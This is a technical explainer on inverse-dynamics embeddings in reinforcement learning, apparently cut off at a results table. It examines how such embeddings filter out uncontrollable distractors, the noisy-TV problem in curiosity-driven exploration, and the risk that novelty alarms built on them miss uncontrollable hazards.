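# Inverse-dynamics embeddings and the uncontrollable hazards they discard

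## Agents, embeddings and novelty alarms

An inverse-dynamics embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from what an agent (a robot, say, or a program playing a game) observes. Engineers train the network by having a second network guess which action the agent took, given the numbers from before and after the action. Anything the agent's actions change is useful for this guess, but recording most other things does not improve it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used embeddings of this kind so that leaves moving in a breeze, or a change in the light, would not hold up an exploring agent.

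Some things an agent cannot influence are dangerous. If a safety alarm uses only the embedding, it will not detect dangers that the embedding leaves out.

Suppose a small robot carries parcels across a delivery yard and finds its way by camera. Its position is a controllable feature, because the robot changes it by turning its wheels. An advertising screen flickers on the far wall, and a lorry is reversing towards the loading bay, driven by someone who has not seen the robot. The screen and the lorry are both uncontrollable features, which evolve in the same way whatever the robot does. The screen is a distractor because its flicker makes no difference to what the robot ought to do, but the lorry is a hazard because it can crush the robot or a person standing next to it.

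### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The yard robot might receive +1 for each parcel it delivers and −100 for a collision.

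The standard mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that the world will be in state s′ at the next step if it is in state s now and the agent takes action a. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A single photograph of the yard fails this test, since a parked lorry and a rolling one can look the same in it. Murphy therefore distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the agent's observation of it, which makes the frame a partially observed Markov decision process. A common workaround is to give the agent some recent history. Pathak and colleagues gave their agents the current video frame and the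 three before it.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the frame with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is only the charge of its battery, high or low. If it keeps searching on a low battery, the charge stays low with probability β and runs out with probability 1 − β, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Everything in that state depends on the robot's choices. In the yard, by contrast, a state combines the robot's position, the advert on the screen and the movement of the lorry, and the probabilities of what the screen and the lorry do next are the same whichever action the robot takes.

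### Embeddings and shared information

A camera image is a long list of numbers. Even the small greyscale images in the experiments of Pathak and colleagues, at 42 by 42 pixels, contain 1,764 numbers each. An encoder is a network that turns an observation x into a much shorter vector φ(x), called an embedding. A forward model is a network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action. An inverse model is a network that predicts the action from the embeddings before and after it.

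Shortening loses something, and mutual information is the usual measure of how much remains. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about an unknown quantity, which one counts in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at carries one bit. Suppose a friend looks at it and reports the result truthfully. The report removes all the uncertainty, so coin and report share one bit of mutual information. If the friend has looked at some other coin, the report removes nothing and the two share zero bits. If the friend looks at the right coin but misreads one toss in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, and the shared information is about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

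I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before one learns Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards.

Suppose the robot now tosses the coin and drives forward on heads and back on tails. Its positions before and after the move reveal the action, so together they share one bit with it. Two successive adverts on the screen share zero bits with the action. Two successive positions of the lorry also share zero, as long as the driver ignores the robot and the lorry hasn't touched it. Mutual information also doesn't measure stakes, so one bit about which advert is showing counts as much as one bit about whether the lorry is moving.

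### Two uses for a novelty score

A novelty score measures how much the current observation differs from past experience. Agents use these scores in both training and deployment, with nearly opposite effects on their behaviour.

In training, the difficulty is that rewards can be very rare. One of the tasks in the work of Pathak and colleagues is a video-game maze of nine rooms in which the agent gets +1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. From the farthest room even a perfect route takes about 350 steps, and an agent that wanders at random has little chance of ever learning that the vest exists. So researchers pay the agent an extra reward, an exploration bonus, for reaching what is new to it. Some bonuses depend on how seldom the agent has visited a state. Others depend on how badly the agent's own model predicted what happened. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale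 Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the bonus as the surprisal of the next embedding,

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a),

where x′ is the observation that follows x. The less probable the outcome was under the forward model, the bigger the payment. In practice they use the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. The bonus can make all the difference: in a nine-room maze of their own, an agent with only the reward at the goal never found the goal in any trial, while agents with the bonus typically ended up reaching it every time.

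Once an agent is deployed, the same kind of number can serve as an alarm. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes this approach for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor computes one number from the run so far, measuring how far it departs from successful runs, and raises an alarm the first time that number exceeds a threshold. A good monitor catches failing runs early and raises few false alarms. Such monitors are appealing largely because they can work without examples of failure, and recordings of serious accidents are impractical to collect in large numbers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor that detects failures as they happen and was built without failure data.

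When the alarm fires, the agent defers by pausing, asking a mentor (a person or a trusted system) for advice, or handing the mentor control. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple rule, taken from earlier work on learning to defer, that the agent should hand over when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The survey adds that a warning has to arrive while recovery is still possible. *RESCUE* (2026) judged alarms by what happened after the robot acted on them, and found that acting on an alarm could do more harm than good even when the monitor scored well on detection and timing.

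### The television that is always new

Both uses fail on noise if the score comes from raw pixels. In a classic thought experiment from *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) imagined one agent that always stays in the dark and another that sits in front of a screen full of white noise. The first sees nothing new. For the second, as Pathak and colleagues put it in their retelling, "every state will be novel", because nobody can predict the next value of any pixel. An agent that gets a bonus for prediction error can therefore keep collecting it there for ever. Schmidhuber writes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, from 2010, that his own 1990 design, which rewarded prediction error, drew agents towards noise.

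The usual diagnosis separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not yet knowing how the world works, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain even with infinite data. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the noisy-television problem as mistaking aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty. It also notes that the television may already be on, like the screen in the yard, or the agent may hold the remote control and set off the noise itself.

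Burda and colleagues built the remote-control version by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that had a novelty bonus with a goal-reaching agent called SGCRL in a small grid world where one room held a noisy television. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as SGCRL did. Its success rate fell only modestly, by about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL. The exploration method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) avoided the trap and covered the whole of a large grid that had a noisy region in it.

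The consequences are different for an alarm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the advertising screen fills 400 pixels of the robot's picture. The robot takes a new picture once a second, and each time the whole screen jumps to a fresh random brightness. The best possible prediction is the middle value, 0.5. If the novelty score is the sum of the squared errors, the screen alone produces a score between 0 and 100, with an average of 33. Now the lorry starts to reverse at the far end of the yard. Nothing like it was in the training data, and 40 pixels are wrong by 0.5 each, which adds 10 to the score. With a low threshold, the screen keeps setting off the alarm, which summons the mentor all day. With a threshold of 100, the screen never sets off the alarm by itself, but the distant lorry does so in only about one picture in twenty, when the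 screen happens to be close to its brightest or darkest, so the average wait is about twenty seconds. The odds improve as the lorry gets closer and fills more of the picture.

One remedy is to reward learning instead of surprise. Schmidhuber holds that white noise is boring, and novel only in Shannon's statistical sense, which he rejects for this purpose. In his view, data are interesting while the agent's predictions of them are still improving, and predictions of noise cannot improve. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a similar shift in research on artificial curiosity, from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand. Pathak and colleagues did not take this approach in 2017 because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* has since taken it up. The approach still looks unpromising for an alarm, since progress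 shows only after the model has trained on the new observation, and a robot behind a reversing lorry does not have time for that training.

The other remedy is to keep the score but compute it on an embedding that leaves out the noise. Raw pixels are a poor basis for the score even without a television in the room. In tests by Burda and colleagues on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., curiosity based on pixel prediction did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. Pathak and colleagues said the embedding should represent whatever the agent controls, and also anything outside its control that can affect it, such as a vehicle that somebody else is driving. It should leave out only things that the agent cannot control and that cannot affect it, such as moving leaves. By that standard, the yard robot's embedding must keep the robot's position and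 the lorry, and drop the screen.

It is much less clear whether training on actions produces such an embedding. Burda and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, rated several kinds of embedding on whether they contain all the important information. They gave inverse-dynamics features a "maybe" because the features might leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The coin-tossing robot illustrates the concern. Its own action is the only training signal, and neither the screen nor the lorry carries any information about that action, which raises the question of whether one filter can remove the screen and keep the lorry.

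## How predicting actions shapes an embedding

Whether one filter can remove the screen and keep the lorry depends on what the training rewards. Training an encoder to predict the action rewards it for keeping some features, but not the lorry. Many systems also train a forward model, whose errors can penalise the encoder for keeping other features. The penalty for keeping the lorry is smaller when somebody drives it steadily.

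### A training step

Each training example consists of an observation x, the action a that the agent took, and the next observation x′. From the embeddings φ(x) and φ(x′), the inverse model gives a probability to every action the agent could have taken. In the video-game maze of Pathak and colleagues there were four of these: moving forward, left or right, and doing nothing. The inverse loss measures how bad the guess was:

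L_inv = −log q(a | φ(x), φ(x′)),

where q is the probability that the inverse model gave to the action the agent really took. Suppose the yard robot has two moves. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives the right move a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. At 0.9 the loss is 0.15 bits, and at 1 it is zero.

The training program next computes how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number in the two networks) would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The calculation runs backwards from the guess through the inverse model and then the encoder, so a bad guess changes the embedding too. Nobody labels the robot or the lorry in the images, but after many steps the encoder produces numbers from which the action is easy to predict.

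Pathak and colleagues also train a forward model f, with the loss

L_fwd = ½ ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²,

and add the two as (1 − β) L_inv + β L_fwd, where β lies between 0 and 1 and sets their relative weight.

This pairing of losses predates its use for curiosity. In *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), Agrawal, Nair and colleagues trained a robot on more than 100,000 pokes at objects on a table. The inverse model used pictures from before and after each poke to predict where the robot had poked, at what angle and how far. In simulation, adding a forward loss helped with 10,000 or 20,000 examples but made little difference with 100,000. The forward loss cannot work alone, because an encoder that outputs zero for every image makes the next embedding perfectly predictable but retains no information about the image. The inverse loss rules out that encoder. *Independently Controllable Features*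 (2017), by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, instead pairs each feature with a policy that changes it and leaves the other features alone.

### Counting the bits in the yard

Write Z and Z′ for the embeddings before and after the action A. Averaged over the data, the lowest loss that any inverse model can reach is H(A | Z, Z′), the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows both embeddings. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, write the matching objective as

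I(A; Z′ | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′).

This is the information about the action that the second embedding adds to the first. Training on the inverse loss lowers the last term. If the yard robot again tosses a coin for each move and the lorry driver ignores it, the second-to-last term is fixed at 1 bit. Three possible embeddings then score as follows.

| What the embedding holds | H(A \| Z) | H(A \| Z, Z′) | Information about the action |
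|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and lorry | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Robot's position | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Position, screen and lorry | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An embedding that records only position already reaches the one-bit ceiling, so also recording the lorry does not raise its score. Pathak and colleagues write that the encoder has "no incentive" to represent features that the agent's actions do not influence. This description covers the lorry as well as the screen, although they wanted the embedding to keep such vehicles.

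A single-step inverse loss does not require the embedding to encode the whole position. Suppose the robot moves one metre at a time, and the encoder records only the remainder when its position is divided by three. Moving forward changes the remainder from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0. Moving back reverses these changes, so the embeddings before and after a move still provide the full bit of information about the action. But metre 2 and metre 5 now have the same embedding, which is called aliasing. Inverse models that compare observations several steps apart require the embedding to encode more of the position.

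### Why an encoder drops a feature

An encoder can keep a feature that doesn't help it predict actions. Even an untrained encoder with random weights passes on some of what is in the image, and the inverse loss doesn't penalize keeping information that is merely useless. An encoder with spare capacity could therefore go on recording the lorry indefinitely unless something other than the inverse loss creates pressure to drop it.

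A bottleneck, meaning a limit on how much the embedding can hold, makes features compete for space. If the embedding has room for only one number, an encoder that uses it to represent the lorry loses the entire bit of information about the action.

The forward loss penalizes unpredictable information even when the embedding has room for it. Suppose one number in the embedding equals the random brightness of the screen. Even the best forecast then has an average squared error of 1/12. Dropping the number removes this error without making the action harder to predict. Shrinking the number also removes most of the error, since a tenfold reduction cuts the squared error a hundredfold.

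Suppose the embedding holds the lorry's position and speed. If the lorry reverses at a steady half metre a second, the forward model can predict both, and keeping them adds almost nothing to the loss. If the driver brakes and swerves without warning, the forward model makes errors again, and dropping the lorry along with the screen would lower the loss. The forward loss therefore penalises uncontrollable features for being unpredictable, regardless of how dangerous they are. This holds only if the forward error is used to update the encoder's weights, which engineers decide when they set up the training.

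### Sensorimotor world models

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, let both errors reach the encoder. A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from an action, so that a planner can try actions out inside it. They train theirs on recorded images and actions, without rewards, and minimise

L = L_fwd + λ L_inv,

where λ sets the strength of the inverse loss. Their actions are continuous quantities such as displacements, so L_inv is the squared distance between the predicted action and the real one. In their account, only the inverse loss trained the encoder in the 2017 curiosity system, although Pathak and colleagues describe optimising the two losses jointly.

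Here the inverse loss also prevents collapse. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding has a forward loss of zero. But the inverse model then gets the same input every time, so the best it can do is predict the average action, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions. The loss can fall below that only if the embeddings carry some information.

The first tests used tiny artificial worlds. In the simplest, the image is a white square of 64 by 64 pixels with one coloured dot, and the action moves the dot by up to 16 pixels along each axis. The encoder outputs 64 numbers. To count the independent directions the embeddings used, Ivashkov and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Two components held almost all the variation, matching the dot's two coordinates. With λ set to zero, the encoder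 mapped every image to the same point.

They then changed what the actions controlled. Two separately controlled dots gave four significant components, and two dots that moved together under one command gave two. One controlled dot and one that moved at random also gave two, so the embedding left out the random dot although it was just as visible. A world with one coupled pair, two separately controlled dots and a random dot gave six. In all four worlds, the number of significant components matched the number of controllable dimensions.

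A further test kept the picture the same and varied only the agent's controls. A lopsided triangle moved and turned on a plane. In one version, the recorded actions covered both movement and rotation. In another, they covered only movement, while the triangle still turned at random. A third had no actions. After training, Ivashkov and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a separate network to redraw the image from the embedding. With full control, the redrawn triangle was sharp and pointed the right way. With control of movement only, it was a round blur in the right place. Without any actions, the embedding collapsed, and the drawing showed an average over all the places the triangle might be.

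These results are clear, but every uncontrolled feature in them moved at random, so the forward loss penalised keeping it. A steadily reversing lorry is a different case. The paper's own analysis helps to show why. It starts from a condition that an ideal encoder and forward model would meet:

φ(a(x)) = g_a(φ(x)),

where a(x) is the image after action a, and g_a is the forward model's prediction for that action. Encoding after the action should give the same result as encoding first and letting the forward model apply the action. If the condition holds exactly, predictions for two actions in a row also combine correctly. In the one-dot world it held approximately: a forecast five steps long stayed close to the true embeddings, and a given action shifted the embedding by about the same amount wherever the dot stood.

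The condition alone does not determine what an embedding contains, because an encoder that outputs a constant and one that copies the whole image both meet it. The inverse loss rules out the constant. Copying the whole image increases the forward model's error, because no model can predict where the random dot will go next. A lorry that kept to a fixed timetable would not add to this error, because its movements could be predicted.

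### Planning with the embeddings

Ivashkov and colleagues next used the model for control in four simulated tasks: steering a dot through a doorway between two rooms, bringing a two-jointed arm into a given pose (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and moving a cube with a gripper. The planner encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It samples 300 sequences of actions, uses the forward model to predict where each leads, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal's embedding, and samples new sequences around those.

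The main baseline was LeWorldModel, which prevents collapse without an inverse loss by pushing the embeddings as a whole towards a bell-shaped distribution. The two models did about equally well on the three flat tasks. On the cube task, the sensorimotor model succeeded in 84% of trials and LeWorldModel in 59%.

The true lead on the cube task may be smaller. Ivashkov and colleagues gave the rival model one frame of history, the same as their own, but its designers use three on this task. The rival's original paper reported 74% success, according to Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, and Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, got 66% when they retrained the model. The cube task is also a poor test of what an embedding captures. Byrd and colleagues found that moving the camera so that the robot was out of view did not change the success rate. The controller sends the gripper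 straight to a commanded point, and the planner needs an image only to identify the goal.

Push-T is more revealing, because the agent can move the block only by touching it. Ivashkov and colleagues trained simple probes to read physical quantities from the frozen embeddings and scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true value that a probe accounts for. A linear probe scored 0.99 for the agent's position but 0.66 for the block's orientation, where the rival scored 0.93. A more flexible probe narrowed the orientation gap to 0.88 against 0.99, so the embedding still held much of the orientation, but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read.

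Boylan and Hokamp found a bigger shortfall with a similar inverse loss, which they gave the same weight for every task. The score for orientation was 0.51, against 0.79 for the rival, and task success was 86%, against 93%. They attribute this to the inverse loss favouring features that distinguish one action from another, since the agent's commands have little visible effect on the block until the agent touches it. If they are right, the embedding retains less about a feature the less the agent can influence it, and the lorry is the extreme case because no command affects it.

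Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*. They built a pushing task in which a small disc seldom hits any of several small objects. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, and probes could recover neither the disc nor the objects from its embeddings. With an added inverse loss, it succeeded in 35% of trials, and probes recovered both. This result does not follow from the counting argument, because the action does not determine where the objects are, and Strohm and colleagues present it as an empirical finding. However, the agent can push these objects, and the repaired model kept LeWorldModel's pressure towards spread-out embeddings, which may have helped to preserve information about the objects.

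Two controls show where the effect comes from. Shuffling the recorded actions so that they no longer matched the images brought success back down to 0.2%. When the inverse loss trained only the forward model, not the encoder, the model succeeded in 4 of 400 trials (1%). The embedding therefore improves when errors in predicting the real actions are used to train the encoder, and the extra network achieves little by itself.

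### Instability and stated limits

The two losses are hard to balance. In Ivashkov and colleagues' experiments, the best λ ranged from 0.1 for the two rooms to 30 for Push-T, and the value that suited the rooms made the Reacher model collapse to near-random performance. Boylan and Hokamp used a single fixed weight, and a model of this type collapsed in two of their three training runs on Reacher. They avoided this by training the inverse model to pick the true action out of all the actions in a training batch. A collapsed encoder gives the same output for every step, so the inverse model cannot pick the action better than chance. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the inverse model only the difference between the two embeddings. They argue that an inverse model given both embeddings can rely on cues in the second one that merely correlate with the action, without the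 embeddings recording the movement itself.

The same training that cleanly removed one wandering dot can also lose the agent itself when distractors are numerous or the agent is small. Byrd and colleagues retrained the sensorimotor model on images with coloured rectangles sliding along the edges, where they never covered the task. Two rectangles made no difference on three of the tasks. But on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image, success with two rectangles was 10%, compared with 66% in the original paper without rectangles. The Reacher embedding collapsed rather than filling up with rectangles, and a network trained to redraw the image from it could no longer show the arm. Larger numbers of rectangles also hurt other tasks. With 64, success on Push-T fell from 86% to 27%, and with 32, success in the two rooms fell from 98% to 46%.

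Byrd and colleagues' own model, which reserves a separate part of the embedding for uncontrollable features and ignores that part when planning, kept 48% on Reacher. The model assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues say it would need to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot.

Ivashkov and colleagues list several limits of their method. It needs actions whose effects show in consecutive images, and it fails when two actions produce the same visible change. The encoder sees one frame at a time, so it cannot record speed. If the behaviour policy is biased, an uncontrollable feature may happen to vary with the actions, and the encoder may therefore keep it. All the experiments were simulations of moderate size.

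They also accept that the method may discard information needed for a later task if that task depends on something the training actions did not affect, and they "consider this a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable for a planner whose goals all concern things it can move, but the yard robot must also stay clear of the lorry, which its training actions never affected.

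## How well the embedding ignores distractors

Inverse-dynamics embeddings remove clutter most reliably when it changes independently of the agent's actions and resembles the clutter in the training data. Noise that the agent can trigger remains in the embedding, and models that learn from video without recorded actions encode almost anything that moves.

### White noise and flickering walls

In the first test, in 2017, Pathak and colleagues covered a fixed 40% of the agent's view of a video-game maze with white noise. The agent always started about 270 steps from the vest it had to reach. One version got its exploration bonus from prediction errors in the inverse-dynamics embedding, while another had no inverse model and got its bonus from errors in predicting raw pixels. The two had learned the task about equally fast without the noise, but with it the embedding version still reached a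 perfect score and the pixel version did much worse. White noise is an easy distractor, though, because it looks like nothing else in the maze, and in this test it always filled the same part of the view.

Most video games of that period had few distractors for the embedding to ignore. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random player in 75% of the games, and agents with features from a random, untrained encoder did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the games. Their advantage was clearer when the scenery changed. After training on a daytime level of Super Mario Bros., curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features carried over to a level with night-time colours, but curiosity based on random features did not.

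In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze that separated trained and untrained encoders much more sharply. Their Random Disco Maze is a grid of 21 by 21 cells with a new layout in every episode. The agent moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends if it steps into a wall. At every step, each piece of wall randomly takes one of five colours. With 200 pieces of wall there are 5²⁰⁰ possible colourings, so the agent practically never sees the same picture twice. The agent's only reward was a bonus for reaching states whose embeddings differed from those stored earlier in the episode.

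The score was the share of the maze's positions that the agent visited. With an inverse-dynamics embedding, the agent learned to explore whatever maze it was in. It followed each branch as far as it could and then turned back, often retracing a few dozen steps to reach a part it had missed. With an untrained encoder, it learned to avoid the walls but then stepped back and forth between two cells, because the new colours made every visit look different. Random network distillation, which pays a bonus when one network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network, produced no real exploration either. Only the bonus used the embedding, and the network that chose the moves still received the whole picture, including the walls.

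The full Never Give Up agent also multiplied its bonus by a random-network factor computed from the raw picture. On the Atari game Pitfall!, a simplified version of the agent averaged 15,200 points without this factor and 9,400 with it, although scores varied widely between runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect several causes, including the on-screen timer, which keeps making the picture new. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the same factor raised the score from 3,000 to 8,700, so a novelty score computed from the whole picture can help even though it responds to distractors.

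Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain the need for the filter with the example of an agent navigating a busy city. Pedestrians and vehicles make every view new, so without the filter the agent could keep collecting bonuses while standing still. Unlike the wall colours in the maze, a vehicle can run the agent over, and the agent can injure a pedestrian. Pathak and colleagues had wanted the embedding to keep such vehicles, but three years later Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues expected the same training method to remove them. The later account agrees with the bit count for the lorry.

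### Moving video backgrounds

Recent tests use more natural clutter. In the Distracting Control Suite, simulated bodies such as a running cheetah and a walking humanoid move in front of video footage while the camera shakes and the body changes colour. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, used 60 background videos and recorded 5,000 runs for each of four tasks. They trained a multi-step inverse model on the true actions, then a separate network to redraw the picture from the embedding. The redrawn pictures lacked both the background video and the body's colour. This agrees with the result for the randomly moving dot, and the clutter was far more varied, although the embedding may still contain traces of what the network failed to redraw.

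The embedding was worse at ignoring backgrounds that were not in its training data. Nikulin and colleagues tested how well an inverse model trained on a small labelled dataset predicted actions in front of new background videos. However many labels it had, it did worse than a rival that had also trained on a large amount of unlabelled video, probably because the small dataset contained too few kinds of background. An encoder can therefore learn to ignore the adverts it trained on and still react to a new one, which could cause a false alarm in the yard.

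Other methods use inverse dynamics as one of several parts. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents with simple distractors in the background and tested them with natural videos there instead. When the researchers added the parts of the method one by one, the inverse model brought a large improvement, and adding a forward model as well gave the best results. *MInCo* (2025) makes two altered copies of every picture. Its inverse model predicts the action from the first copy of the earlier picture and the second copy of the later one, and then the other way round. Cues that differ between the copies help little with this prediction, which should push the encoder towards the parts of the scene that the agent controls.

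These results are compatible with the collapse that Byrd and colleagues found on the Reacher task, where two sliding rectangles were enough to make the embedding lose information about a thin robot arm. The bodies in the Distracting Control Suite fill much more of the picture than the arm does. How well the embedding ignores distractors seems to depend on how visible the agent is, as well as on the clutter.

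### Noise that the agent sets off

The embedding can discard a distractor without increasing the inverse loss only if the distractor carries no information about the action. Burda and colleagues put a television with a remote control in their maze, which breaks this condition. The inverse model can identify the channel-changing action from the change in the picture.

The encoder, however, processes one observation at a time, so it cannot record the change itself. It has to record something about each picture for the inverse model to compare. Suppose there are very many channels and the embedding holds one bit about the current one, such as whether its number is odd. A random switch leaves that bit unchanged half the time, so the inverse model misses half the switches. With two bits it misses a quarter, and with ten about one in a thousand. The inverse loss thus rewards the encoder for recording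 the television in more and more detail, although nobody can predict the next channel.

The forward model then fails every time the agent presses the button, and the agent gets a bonus for each failure. Burda and colleagues point out that better learning would not solve this, because even with a perfect forward model, the average bonus equals the entropy of what happens next. The agent therefore seeks out the most random outcomes it can find. They had not seen the problem in their video games and built the maze to produce it. The television slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics features and random features.

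Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, produced the same trap in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by giving the agent an extra action that replaced the next frame of the game with random small photographs. Curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features or on random network distillation did better than curiosity based on raw pixels when this action was unavailable, but agents using either of the first two methods fell into the trap when it was added.

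Their remedy was to estimate how much of the prediction error no amount of learning could remove. The forward network predicts the next picture x′ and also the variance σ² that it expects in each pixel. The bonus is the average over all pixels of

(x′ − x̂′)² − η σ²,

where x̂′ is the predicted value and η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract. The network learns σ² from a loss that divides each squared error by the variance and adds a penalty for large variances. Claiming a high variance therefore pays off only where the errors really are large. With the photographs in play, an agent that used this bonus on raw pixels outperformed all the others.

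Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to drive in and out repeatedly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. It covered much less of the maze, but its score rose because new banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, so the score alone would not have revealed the trap. When the researchers subtracted the expected noise, the agent explored more and scored poorly.

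Subtracting the expected noise helps an explorer more than it would help an alarm. In the yard example, subtracting the flickering screen's average of 33 leaves a score that swings between −33 and 67 and averages zero. An exploring agent learns from many steps, so the swings largely cancel out. An alarm has to judge each picture as it comes, so the swings would still hide a distant lorry that adds 10 to the score. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable on data unlike the training data, which is where an alarm would need them most.

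### Video without recorded actions

Everything so far assumes that the agent's actions were recorded, but most video has no such record. To learn from this video, researchers use latent-action models, which learn their own code for the actions. An inverse model takes two successive frames and outputs a short vector, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and this vector. The error in the predicted frame is the only training signal. Afterwards, a small set of labelled recordings is enough to train a decoder that translates latent actions into real ones.

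This works in a plain scene, where the agent's actions explain nearly all the changes between frames. Now suppose that a fixed camera films the yard. If the forward model lacks the screen's next brightness, its squared error rises by an average of 33. Suppose also that each move of the robot changes 40 pixels by 0.5, so that lacking the move adds 10. If a linear model's latent action can hold only one number, it will record the brightness of the advert on the screen instead of the robot's move, because that reduces the error more.

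*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves that training a linear latent action model is equivalent to principal component analysis on the controllable changes and noise combined, provided that the changes between frames are uncorrelated with the current frame. The latent action therefore captures whatever varies most, whether it is controllable or noise.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of training cannot produce a clean latent action, meaning one that leaves out the background. The background's next state is visible only in the second frame, and the forward model receives information about that frame only through the latent action. Leaving the background out therefore increases the forward model's error, so the best solution includes it. Their proof covers linear models with a background that varies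 in every direction, but they also tested LAPA, a published nonlinear model.

The test used recordings of a robot arm and altered copies in which a different robot made the same movements. The inverse-dynamics model computed the latent action from an original first frame and an altered second frame, and the forward model then used it to predict the next frame from the original first frame. If the latent action had held only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot after its move. Instead it resembled the altered frame, so the latent action had carried over much of that frame's appearance. The prediction matched the true next frame 7.3 decibels worse than a normal prediction did, which corresponds to about five times the squared error. It matched the altered frame only 1.9 decibels worse than a normal prediction made entirely from altered frames did.

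A tight bottleneck pushes distractors out of the embedding when the training target is the true action. When the target is the whole next frame, it can push out the action instead, because the distractors may explain more of the frame than the action does. Nikulin and colleagues saw this when they shrank their model's latent action from 8,192 numbers to 64. The performance of the agent trained on it fell by 63%. When training included some true action labels, performance fell by 16%.

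Action labels generally helped. With true actions for about 2.5% of the data, Nikulin and colleagues reached an average score of 0.44, where 1 is the score of an agent that imitated the fully labelled data. This was about four times the score without labels during that stage of training. On real robot recordings, Lee and colleagues found that labels cut the normalised error in recovering the true movements from 0.419 to 0.120. Their results were weaker on a simulated cheetah with changing colours and camera angles, where the plain model earned 5% of the reference return and the various remedies raised this to between 15% and 18%.

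An embedding can still contain distractors even when its latent actions improve. Nikulin and colleagues could reconstruct the background videos from the embeddings of their latent-action model, even though it was trained with labels. These embeddings fail to filter out distractors such as adverts, but they might also keep hazards such as the lorry.

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without the labels by using an existing image-segmentation model, SAM, to mark which pixels belong to the agent. It then counts the forward model's errors only on those pixels. The table gives the results on four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. Return is a fraction of the expert's, and action error is the normalised error in predicting the true action from the latent one.

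| Model | Return, plain scene | Return, distractors | Action error, plain scene | Action error, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or masks (LAPO) | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0.297 | 0.511 |
| Action labels | 0.608 | 0.566 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
| Masks from SAM | 0.493 | 0.358 | 0.213 | 0.233 |

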